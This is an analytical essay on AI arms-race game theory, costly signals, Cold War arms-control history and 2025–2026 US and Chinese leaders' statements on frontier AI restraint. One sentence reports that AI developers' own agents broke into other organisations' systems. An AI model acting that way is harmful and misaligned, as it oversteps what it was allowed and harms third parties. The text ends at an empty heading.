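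Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums. When the first-round stakes were lowest, fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves came from players who preferred joint restraint. At the highest stakes, nearly 85% did. Cooperation was therefore better evidence of that preference when it was riskier, as the model predicts. But when initial trust was one third, pairs who both preferred joint restraint still failed to achieve it in the second round 60–80% of the time, even with intermediate stakes. Governments may behave differently from students playing for small sums, but the result is a reason not to treat every failure to cooperate as proof that one side wanted to win.

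Observers may also misread signals in a consistent direction. In *Quick on the Draw*, an experiment on how Americans interpret other states' actions, mobilising even a small part of an army seemed aggressive, while removing even a large part didn't seem conciliatory. American analysts could likewise fail to recognise Chinese restraint as conciliatory.

### Costly signals in AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these ideas to AI. It adds two categories to sunk costs and tied hands. Installment costs are those the sender incurs in the future, and reducible costs are those it incurs at the outset but can offset later through its own actions. CSET counts a statement or act as costly if the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm for failing to make good on it. But a government that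 wants the lead might also be willing to accept that harm. The last column of the table therefore applies a stricter test to CSET's examples, which is whether a government that wants the lead would be unwilling to accept it.

| Type of cost | CSET's examples | Would a government that wants the lead do it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Public AI policies, votes in multilateral bodies, promises to test models | Probably, unless someone will punish it for breaking its word |
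| Sunk costs | Licensing and registration rules, large testing facilities | Often, since testing also makes its own models more reliable |
| Installment costs | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres | Less likely, if its rival can see the results |
| Reducible costs | More interpretable models, work on technical standards | Often, since it has to understand and control the systems it hopes to win with |

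Only ongoing verification does well on this test, and only if the rival can see the results. A government could build an excellent chip-tracking system and use it only to manage its own pursuit of a lead.

CSET's case studies cover military AI and autonomy, American promotion of "democratic AI" and private companies' release of large language models. They show that a signal can be risky for the sender even when it isn't aimed at the rival. American support for democratic AI could alienate partners who don't share democratic values, and it exposes the United States to charges of hypocrisy. By accepting those risks, Washington may show that it cares about democratic values, but not whether it would stop training frontier models if China did.

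### How far evidence should move an observer

An observer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much they should learn from a signal. They start with a prior probability that a state prefers joint restraint, then compare how often states with that preference would send the signal with how often other states would.

Suppose that the prior is 30%, and that the state declares its support for joint restraint. If 90% of the states that prefer joint restraint would make this statement, and so would 80% of the others, the new probability is

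$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.27}{0.83} \approx 33\%.$$

Now suppose that the state instead does something costly, which 50% of the states that prefer joint restraint would do but only 5% of the others. The new probability is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.15}{0.185} \approx 81\%.$$

Nine in ten sincere states would make the statement, but nearly as many insincere ones would too, so it barely changes the observer's view. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which is about 1.1 for the statement and 10 for the act. If both types of state would race in the circumstances, the ratio for racing is 1 and the observer's probability stays at 30%.

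Hearing the statement ten times adds little to hearing it once, because whatever led the state to make it will probably lead the state to repeat it. Silence would be more informative. Only 10% of the states that prefer joint restraint would stay silent, against 20% of the others, so silence lowers the probability that a state prefers joint restraint to about 18%. Failing to send the costly signal also lowers it to about 18%. That failure is some evidence that the state prefers the lead, but far from proof, because half of the states that prefer joint restraint wouldn't send the signal either.

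All of these percentages are invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate. The hardest is usually how often a state that wants the lead would do the same thing. The observer's starting estimate also matters a lot, so two experts can agree on what a government did and still disagree on what it wants. After the costly act, an observer who started at 10% would reach only 53%, while one who started at 60% would reach 94%.

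Even with an 81% chance that the rival prefers joint restraint, the chance that it will hold back may be lower, because it may still race out of fear. If a government needs to be two thirds sure of restraint before it stops, a rival that prefers joint restraint must also be at least 82% likely to act on that preference.

### Why a refusal need not show a wish to win

A government may turn down a deal because it dislikes the inspections that would enforce it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements, and the two sides arm even though both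 would be better off if neither did.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War, even though it had nothing to hide, because it thought the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other governments unconvinced that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes.

The same trade-off could be severe for AI. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a banned model might also see how the country trains its permitted models and what its armed forces do with them. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, points out that foundation models, which have broad capabilities and many uses, make it easier to turn civilian systems to military purposes. This makes it hard to tell what another state intends by building them. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*,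 write that states may want to limit a costly military competition in such technologies without giving up valuable civilian uses. A government might therefore prefer joint restraint but still refuse a halt in order to protect its secrets or its economy.

An observer can sometimes check whether inspections are a government's real objection to a limit. Coe and Vaynman note that between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit construction of large warships because they could verify those limits through espionage. If a government rejects even a limit that its rival can check from outside, fear of inspectors can't be the reason. A government that objects only to inspectors should also be willing to discuss less intrusive methods.

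Coe and Vaynman also argue that with enough monitoring, a state doesn't need to trust its rival or know whether the rival has aggressive aims, because it detects cheating immediately and responds. The rankings would then matter less, since the other side would resume the race before a cheater could gain the unilateral lead. But their model assumes that a state can add only modestly to its arms before its rival reacts. If a short lead in AI could be decisive, a government would still need to know what its rival wanted.

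### Whether a state has one ranking

The tables treat each government as if it were one person. In reality, a president, a general, an industry minister and the head of an AI company may all rank the outcomes differently, and together they may have no consistent ranking at all. Suppose that three officials decide by majority vote:

- The national leader ranks joint restraint first, a unilateral lead second and a mutual race third.
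- The head of the armed forces ranks a unilateral lead first, a mutual race second and joint restraint third.
- The industry minister ranks a mutual race first, for the growth it brings, joint restraint second and a unilateral lead third, for fear that it would provoke a war.

If officials in a government rank the outcomes differently, one majority may prefer joint restraint to the lead, another the lead to a mutual race, and a third a mutual race to joint restraint. The government's apparent preference then depends on which two outcomes the officials compare.

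Few governments settle such matters by a vote among equals, but a state can still have a ranking if that means the choice that the people with authority over a particular restraint would make. A minister without that authority can't speak for the state, and an AI company's spending mainly shows what the company wants. CSET stresses that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and may have interests at odds with those of their home countries. A government that lets its companies race may not have decided that it wants the lead, although its failure to stop them is weak evidence that it does.

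Disagreements within a government can also block an agreement that its leader wants. Coe and Vaynman attribute much of this difficulty to inspections, because each side refuses monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. If they are right, less revealing verification methods could change the balance inside each government as well as between the two. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the uncertainty that follows a leadership transition or social unrest can also make arms control possible. Evidence about one administration may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

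### Four questions for each piece of evidence

An observer can put the same four questions to a speech, an agreement, a vote or a budget:

1. Which two outcomes does it compare? Only a choice between joint restraint and a unilateral lead separates a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty offer usually compares joint restraint with a mutual race, and a vow to stay ahead compares leading a race with trailing in it.
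2. What did it cost? The cost may be money, a lost opportunity or a penalty for going back on a promise. If the government gave up only something it didn't want, the cost was zero.
3. Would the other type have done the same? A government that wants the lead may also pay for safety research, and one that prefers joint restraint may also reject intrusive inspections.
4. Who spoke for the state? The answer depends on who could actually order the restraint in question, and on whether that person is still in office.

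## What earlier arms-control cases later revealed

Observers during the Cold War could seldom answer all four of those questions about a treaty. Historians can answer more of them because some archives have opened, some officials have defected, and governments have sometimes reversed positions they once defended. Three cases between Washington and Moscow show how far a government's preferences were from what it signed or said.

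### The Biological Weapons Convention

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Over the next three years, his government destroyed its stocks and converted the laboratories. The weapons worked, and *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the programme had "reached fruition after 25 years of effort." But Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons were worth having. His science advisers recommended renouncing them entirely, according to declassified papers collected in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001). The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also sent Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, studies arguing that such weapons were very risky and of little use. Nixon wanted the good publicity too.

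Nixon renounced germ weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise, although the study behind his decision described a Soviet programme. He apparently thought exploited restraint (S) was no worse than a mutual race (P) for these weapons. The United States did not rebuild its arsenal after Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which suggests that it preferred restraint whatever its rival did. A government with that preference is in neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. The renunciation is good evidence of what Washington thought of germ warfare, but little evidence of whether it would give up a weapon it valued.

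Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971. The two superpowers then negotiated the final text and, according to Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. At the end of 1971, the Soviet Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of its own programme, which grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants stood ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

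Neither side could check much. Reporters watched the Americans dispose of their weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured some of the former laboratories. He complained that the visit was superficial (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The complaint was fair, since seeing an empty laboratory doesn't rule out that the work has moved elsewhere. Senate hearings revealed in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stockpile, including 100 grams of anthrax, in breach of Nixon's order.

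American intelligence could see suspicious sites from outside. The US Defense Intelligence Agency identified a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk that had worked on anthrax for years. When anthrax broke out near the plant in 1979, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

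#### Did Moscow want a lead, or fear one?

On the simplest reading, Soviet leaders preferred a unilateral lead (T) to joint restraint (R) and signed to get it. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff hoped to gain superiority from weapons that no adversary knew about or could defend against. He quotes Brezhnev telling a Politburo meeting in 1971 that communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" as large military programmes continued.

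They may instead have thought the Americans were cheating. In that case they believed they were choosing between P and S, and even a government that preferred joint restraint might have carried on. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States still had an offensive programme. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this false belief. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent they ran passed Moscow messages claiming that the programme continued in secret, and officials ended the operation only in mid-1971.

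How much the American deception mattered is disputed. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history, attribute at least some of the increase in Soviet anthrax production to a false belief about the United States. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress, based on interviews with former Soviet officials and senior scientists, that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. The two claims are compatible, because a government that had already decided to cheat might cheat more if it thought its rival was cheating too.

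Fear explains the early years better than the later ones. Soviet intelligence never found an American programme between 1971 and 1992, and Zilinskas thinks its most senior directors must have known there wasn't one. On balance the evidence favours T over R for the officers who ran the programme, but it is weaker for Brezhnev. The documents from the time of the decision remain classified, and most of what historians know about it comes from scientists who were not senior enough to be told the reasons.

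The Soviet Union may not have wanted biological weapons only to gain a lead over the United States. Many of the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed expected the weapons to be used against China, and Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems could reach no part of the United States except Alaska. Even a perfectly verified agreement with Washington would not have removed the Soviet motive to arm against China.

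The diplomats who dealt with other governments did not control the Soviet biological weapons programme either. In January 1990, the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day, according to documents published in Hoffman (2010), *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to end it, but he left the officials who had run it in their posts. Talks on access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996.

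The Biological Weapons Convention suggests that refusing inspections is poor evidence of bad faith. The United States had stopped its weapons programme and the Soviet Union was expanding its own, yet both agreed to a treaty from which on-site inspections had been deleted. In 2001 the United States also refused to sign a protocol that would have added monitoring, because it doubted that monitoring would work and wanted to protect its defensive research and its companies' secrets. This was another instance of the transparency problem. Signing the treaty was equally poor evidence of good faith, since without inspections a state that planned to cheat gave up nothing by signing.

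### The Baruch and Gromyko plans

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting atomic energy under international control. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, taking each step only after a further stage of control was in place. Violators would face punishment that no country could veto.

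Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention banning the possession, production and use of atomic weapons. States would destroy their existing bombs within three months, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). They would consider how to make sure everyone obeyed the convention only after it was in force, and the veto would stay.

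Both plans were meant to eliminate national atomic arsenals, but each would have put the other side at risk in the process. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to submit to control while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone had settled how to check that the Soviet Union wasn't building some. The order each government proposed doesn't show whether it preferred joint restraint to a unilateral lead, because a government would want its rival to move first whether it feared being exploited or hoped to exploit its rival.

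The cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, help explain why the Soviet position on inspection changed that autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway writes that a scientific adviser warned in October that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control, and suggested adding permanent inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later. The cables suggest that he did so more to answer American criticism than to make the significant concession an outsider would have seen.

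Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Holloway thinks Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and that a coherent counter-proposal would do this whether or not agreement was possible. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." Gromyko's certainty suggests that Stalin would have refused any bargain, but the expectation about Truman would have given even a government that preferred joint restraint to a unilateral lead a reason to race.

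Other accounts also disagree about whether an agreement was possible. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) holds that Moscow asked the Americans to disarm first because it knew they would refuse, and that Stalin would not accept anything that might lock in their advantage, even briefly. A history published by the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, calls the failure "a tragedy of mutual distrust," which implies that the two countries could have reached an agreement if they had trusted each other.

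American motives are no clearer. An encyclopedia entry on the *Baruch Plan* notes a continuing debate over whether Washington seriously expected the plan to pass. Time's *Atomic Age*, a report from the period, described the plan as sound but criticized Baruch for treating the slightest suggestion of change as "an outrage and a sacrilege." Still, the list of earlier control proposals in Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), *International Control of Powerful Technology*, begins with one by the physicist Niels Bohr in July 1944, a year before the first bomb existed. Some people close to the American project clearly took the idea seriously, but that doesn't show that Truman would have given up the bomb.

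At the end of 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect. Even with Stalin's cables, historians can't say whether he ranked joint restraint (R) below only a unilateral lead (T) or below a mutual race (P) as well, because nobody offered him a version of joint restraint that he believed in. The cables do show that a government can propose abolishing a weapon, and accept inspection in principle, while working as fast as it can to build one.

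### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. The reasoning was that if one superpower could shoot down the other's missiles, it might strike without fear of retaliation, and the other would build more missiles to get through. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty in 1972, and it stayed in force for 30 years, the last ten after the Soviet Union dissolved.

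On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave Russia the six months' notice required to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He said that the treaty hindered the government's ability to protect Americans from terrorists and "rogue state missile attacks" (*Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush 2001). The technology had also improved, and just over a week earlier an interceptor had hit an intercontinental missile in a test (PBS 2001). Bush had already campaigned on building a missile shield, and he said that the attacks of 11 September made it more urgent (Associated Press, *Putin calls U.S. decision to withdraw from ABM treaty mistake*).

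Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a direct choice between R and T. Russia wanted to keep the treaty, so Washington could have continued joint restraint, but it chose to build missile defenses. However, the new dangers it cited came from third countries, so it may not have been seeking a lead over Russia. The White House agreed with Vladimir Putin that the withdrawal did not threaten Russian security. Putin called the decision mistaken, but Boese, in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, thought he seemed resigned to it. Russia could apparently tolerate exploited restraint because it still had enough missiles to overwhelm any shield the Americans could build.

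A government can abandon joint restraint after 30 years without any change in what its leaders want, if they come to think a missile shield is more likely to work. Suppose it values joint restraint at 3, a working shield at 5 and a failed one at 0. While it gives a shield a 20% chance of working, building alone has an expected value of only 1, so it keeps the treaty. Once it puts the chance above 60%, the expected value exceeds 3, so it leaves. The long period in which both governments kept the treaty may therefore show mainly that missile defence didn't work very well. As models improve, a government's willingness to forgo some use of AI could disappear in the same way, and much faster.

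Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was also open and lawful, unlike the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Moscow had six months to respond before the limits lapsed, which made trusting the treaty less dangerous even though it didn't last.

### Three chosen cases cannot give a rate

Other examples, such as the limits on large warships between the world wars, would make arms control look better. These three were chosen because something later came out about them, which biases the selection. It misses cheating that was never discovered, and also decades of uneventful compliance, which attract few historians. It isn't obvious which omission distorts the picture more. All three cases also involve Moscow rather than Beijing.

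One secret breach in three cases does not show that a third of signatures are insincere, and the cases can't be used to set the percentages in a Bayesian estimate of what the United States or China wants from AI. They do rule out a zero probability that a government seeking a lead would sign a ban, because the Soviet Union did so in 1972.

The better evidence also came too late to help decision-makers. Pasechnik defected 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, and Stalin's cables on the Baruch plan became public more than 70 years after he sent them.

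## What US leaders have said about winning and about restraint

The evidence on what Washington wants starts with what its leaders say in public, because there are no open archives or defectors' accounts of American AI policy. Leaders often talk about winning but rarely say what the United States would do if China stopped. Their answer would indicate whether they prefer joint restraint (R) to a unilateral lead (T), as in a stag hunt, or the reverse, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

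The Biden administration wanted the United States to lead in AI while managing its risks, and its 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed one that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." His AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025) credits it with cutting red tape that had slowed major projects. The plan also told federal agencies to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but a government that wants to win would want those evaluations too. Trump's officials compared leading with falling behind and didn't address the case in which both countries hold back.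 The order and the plan therefore show only that the administration would rather lead a race than trail in one, as practically any government would.

### "Leading by a lot"

By the summer of 2026 Trump was regularly describing AI as a race to be won. In July he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race," according to an agency report in The Morung Express, *Trump says US must win AI race*. In another clip, transcribed in Grabien's *Trump*, he says that whoever wins the AI race "is going to win AI." When reporters asked him on 13 September whether the industry needed stricter rules or a slower pace, he replied that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins," according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026).

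The phrase "whoever wins AI wins" implies that coming first is worth far more than coming second. That makes racing more tempting, but it also makes it worse to hold back while a rival wins. Someone who wants an American victory and someone who only fears a Chinese one could both sincerely say it. In the same exchange, Trump said that authorities "can put guardrails" on AI, so he apparently didn't see winning and guardrails as alternatives.

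His remarks around Xi's visit to Washington later that month come closer to comparing joint restraint with a unilateral lead. On 24 September, before the talks, he posted that "super intelligence," his administration's name for AI, would be a big topic. He added that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the post from Bloomberg, which took it to mean that he expected the summit to produce no guardrails.

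Two days later he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes." *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera report, quotes his reasons for not wanting to work with China: "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," and "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." On 29 September he said that he didn't want to govern AI jointly with Xi because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, according to a Reuters report that KSL published as *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

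Taken literally, Trump was turning down cooperation because the United States was ahead. That puts leading a two-sided race (P+) above joint restraint. Racing while China holds back should be at least as good for him as racing while China races too, so his ranking would be

$$T \ge P^{+} > R.$$

This is deadlock as long as he is confident of leading. It can't be a stag hunt, however confident he is, because joint restraint is no longer his first choice.

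The inference depends on the assumption that Trump was talking about restraint. The phrases "integrate" and "open it up" sound more like pooling technology, and a government could refuse to do that and still be glad to stop training larger models if China did. Governing AI jointly is closer to restraint, but Reuters paraphrased that part rather than quoting Trump. His objection is also ambiguous, because American companies would find it harder to pull further ahead under either an equal limit on both countries or a limit that only American companies obeyed. If he was objecting to an equal limit, he prefers the lead, but if he had a one-sided limit in mind, he was only refusing to let the US be exploited, as any government would.

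The US lead in AI may be smaller than Trump has said. PolitiFact rated his January 2026 claim to be leading "by a lot" half-true. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) found that experts put Chinese models only a few months behind, although the United States had a commanding lead in chips. Trump himself had warned in November 2025 that China could "easily catch" the United States if every state wrote its own AI rules. If he privately thinks the lead is that fragile, he has less reason to prefer racing over joint restraint (deadlock) and more reason to fear being the only one to stop.

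He also dismissed the danger. On 26 September he compared warnings about AI to global warming and the Russia investigation, both of which he calls hoaxes. A leader who thinks the warnings are a hoax puts the risk of catastrophe near zero. If he values winning even slightly more than a safe peace, he will prefer the lead until he changes his mind about the risk.

### From Shenzhen to the White House

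By November Trump was talking about the danger differently. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that governments had to manage very carefully. He then said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI." Asianet Newsable's agency dispatch, *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, has the longest passage from the speech, and Daily Sabah and Anews quote the same words.

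"Globalist" most naturally refers to rules made by international bodies or by many governments at once, so that part of the sentence left Trump free to make a deal with Xi, whom he met a few hours after the speech. The words "anything to control" would have ruled that out, but he can't have meant them literally, since he announced joint guardrails the next day. The speech does show that he prefers the present race, in which he called the United States "the world leader," to restraint under global rules. Countries with no frontier AI of their own would presumably help write such rules, so a president could reject the rules and still want a deal with China.

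After the talks, Trump told Fox News correspondent Aishah Hasnie (Frudd, 2026, Epoch Times) that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. Bloomberg's account in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, also credits Fox News with the claim that both leaders want regulation. The same day, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were good, at least on a minimal basis. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which drew on Reuters.

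Back at the White House on 20 November, Trump said super intelligence "may be too super," and that he and Xi would therefore do "some joint guardrails, the two of us." *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report published by KJZZ, calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. It also says a run of US technology outages had led him to replace his cyber director, so he may have been responding to trouble at home as much as to Xi. At the same press conference, according to Frudd, he said that "whoever wins SI wins" and told reporters to remember it.

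In these remarks Trump prefers some joint regulation to none, which is evidence against deadlock over every possible limit. It is only weak evidence about a halt to frontier AI, because "guardrails" can mean almost anything. KSL reported that in September he had pointed to the Justice Department as an existing guardrail. An executive order he signed in June asked developers to voluntarily submit certain frontier models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Neither the department nor the review limits how capable a model a company may build. If Trump had something like them in mind, "moderate regulations" could barely slow the race.

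He told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value." A halt to frontier training would probably cost American companies and their shareholders an enormous amount of money even if China complied perfectly, so inspecting Chinese data centres would not address his objection. Of his November remarks, this one bears most directly on whether assurance of Chinese compliance would be enough, and it suggests that for a costly halt it wouldn't be.

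### Bessent separates the race from the safeguards

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the lead US official on relations with China. On 20 November, CNBC asked him how Washington could work with Beijing to limit military AI and still win the technology race. He said the understanding that people would stay involved in major military decisions had nothing to do with competition. He also said that the United States was in front in the race and added, "We must stay ahead." Frudd quotes the interview at length, and the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, describes the same distinction.

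On its own, "We must stay ahead" fits any of the games, but Bessent gave a defensive reason for it. He said that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American labs to stay at the frontier. His claim about the attacks is wrong as he put it, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Even so, his reason seems to support the view that Washington races out of fear.

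Bessent's remark may not support the hope that Washington would stop if China did. A halt would not take away the Chinese models that attackers already have. If American labs must stay at the frontier to defend against those models, they would have to keep improving their own even while Chinese labs trained nothing new. Bessent didn't say this, and he might think that existing American models would be good enough for defence once the Chinese had stopped. But a government can prefer a unilateral lead out of fear, so evidence that American leaders are afraid of China doesn't show that they are in a stag hunt.

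Bessent told viewers that the military safeguards had nothing to do with the competition, which implied that the safeguards did not reduce the US lead. By his account, a government determined to win could have agreed to them just as easily.

### A wish to win, or a fear of stopping alone

These statements could mean that American leaders want to win, and may even be in deadlock. The September remarks are the best evidence for this reading. A president who says he would rather not cooperate because he is ahead gives up the chance to lull his rival into slowing down, so his remark is more informative than a friendly one would be.

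Suppose an observer starts with a 30% probability that the United States prefers joint restraint on frontier AI. Suppose also that 20% of leaders with that preference would talk as Trump did in September, and 60% of the others. The probability falls to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.06}{0.48} = 12.5\%.$$

If 90% of leaders who prefer joint restraint would call for "moderate regulations," and 80% of the others would too, the November remarks raise the probability of a preference for joint restraint back to only about 14%. These percentages are invented, like the earlier ones, and an observer who thinks Trump was just playing to American voters before the midterm elections would set the first two much closer together. A president in the middle of negotiations might also pretend not to want a deal to get better terms.

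The other reading is that American leaders are afraid of being the only side to stop, and are open to limits that would preserve the US lead. Trump's 2025 warning about state rules fits this reading, as does House Speaker Mike Johnson's remark on Fox Business in September that the country needs no moratorium "because we'll lose the race to China." Vice President JD Vance had also worried in 2025 that China would carry on if the United States paused. All three preferred a mutual race (P) to exploited restraint (S). But a government ranks S below P in a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma and deadlock, so the fear is evidence against only chicken, where the mutual race is the worst outcome.

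The rest of this reading has the same weakness, because any government that wants the lead would accept limits that don't reduce it. An American offer to accept a limit that would reduce its lead, provided that China accepted it too, would be evidence for a stag hunt. Neither Trump nor Bessent made such an offer that autumn.

The exact wording of US leaders' statements on frontier AI therefore suggests that they would rather win than accept joint restraint, though the evidence is not overwhelming. Trump gave three reasons for refusing to slow down (the United States is ahead, the money is enormous, and the danger is exaggerated), and all three would still apply if China stopped. But these reasons may not last. The lead could shrink, and by November, when he said the technology "may be too super", Trump had already moved some way from calling the warnings a hoax.

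### Dissent in Congress

Some American politicians want to stop advanced AI development. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, reposted it and wrote that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence," according to VOA. She added that this couldn't wait until 2027.

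In the words VOA quotes, Ansari doesn't make the pause depend on China. If she meant the pause to be unconditional, she prefers American restraint to racing whatever Beijing does, as Nixon did with germ weapons. But a short post is weak evidence of how she ranks all the outcomes, and she may have assumed that other countries would have to follow.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, is asking for something much narrower. In June he introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability as the American armed forces adopt AI. Neither has passed. The bills would leave companies free to train more capable models, so Kelly could support both and still want the United States to win the AI race.

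Ansari's post is very weak evidence of what the United States would do now. She is one of 435 House members, and a ban would need a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override his veto. In the autumn of 2026 the Speaker, who largely controls which bills reach the House floor, was on record against a moratorium. But dissent like hers does show that another Congress or president might rank the outcomes differently.

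Congress could also hinder a president who wanted joint restraint. He could promise Xi a halt on his own authority, but he would probably need legislation to bind private companies to it for long, and he would need two thirds of the Senate to approve it as a treaty. Bipartisan Senate talks on regulating AI had stalled by late September, when Ted Cruz, one of the Republicans involved, said he hoped to move forward after the midterms.

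## What Chinese leaders have said about winning and about restraint

Xi Jinping boasts about AI much less than Trump does. In 2026 he called mainly for safety, openness and human control, which encouraged some Americans who want a joint halt. But people often confuse three claims: that AI should be safe, that countries should govern it together, and that China would give up some capability if others did. A government could sincerely believe the first two while racing as fast as it can. Only an offer to give up capability bears on whether China prefers joint restraint (R) to a unilateral lead (T).

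### Plans to lead

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, adopted a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Like the American goal of "dominance," that goal expresses a preference for leading a race over trailing in one. The plan also called for international cooperation on AI rules. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, cites the plan in dating China's willingness to engage on global governance to "at least 2017."

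Xi combined the same two aims in April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. He said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and had to be safe, reliable and controllable. He also told his colleagues to face up to the gaps in Chinese technology and redouble their efforts, with advanced chips and basic software among the priorities. The current five-year plan (2026 to 2030) puts great weight on "AI Plus," a campaign to spread AI throughout the economy.

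Other officials describe the rivalry more bluntly. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the main field of technological competition and a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers. He wrote this in a journal run by China's internet regulator, according to The Insider, a Russian outlet relaying the Washington Post. Chen was complaining about American export controls, so he may have been describing a contest he thinks the United States forced on China, but he expected it to continue.

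### Safe and shared, but not slower

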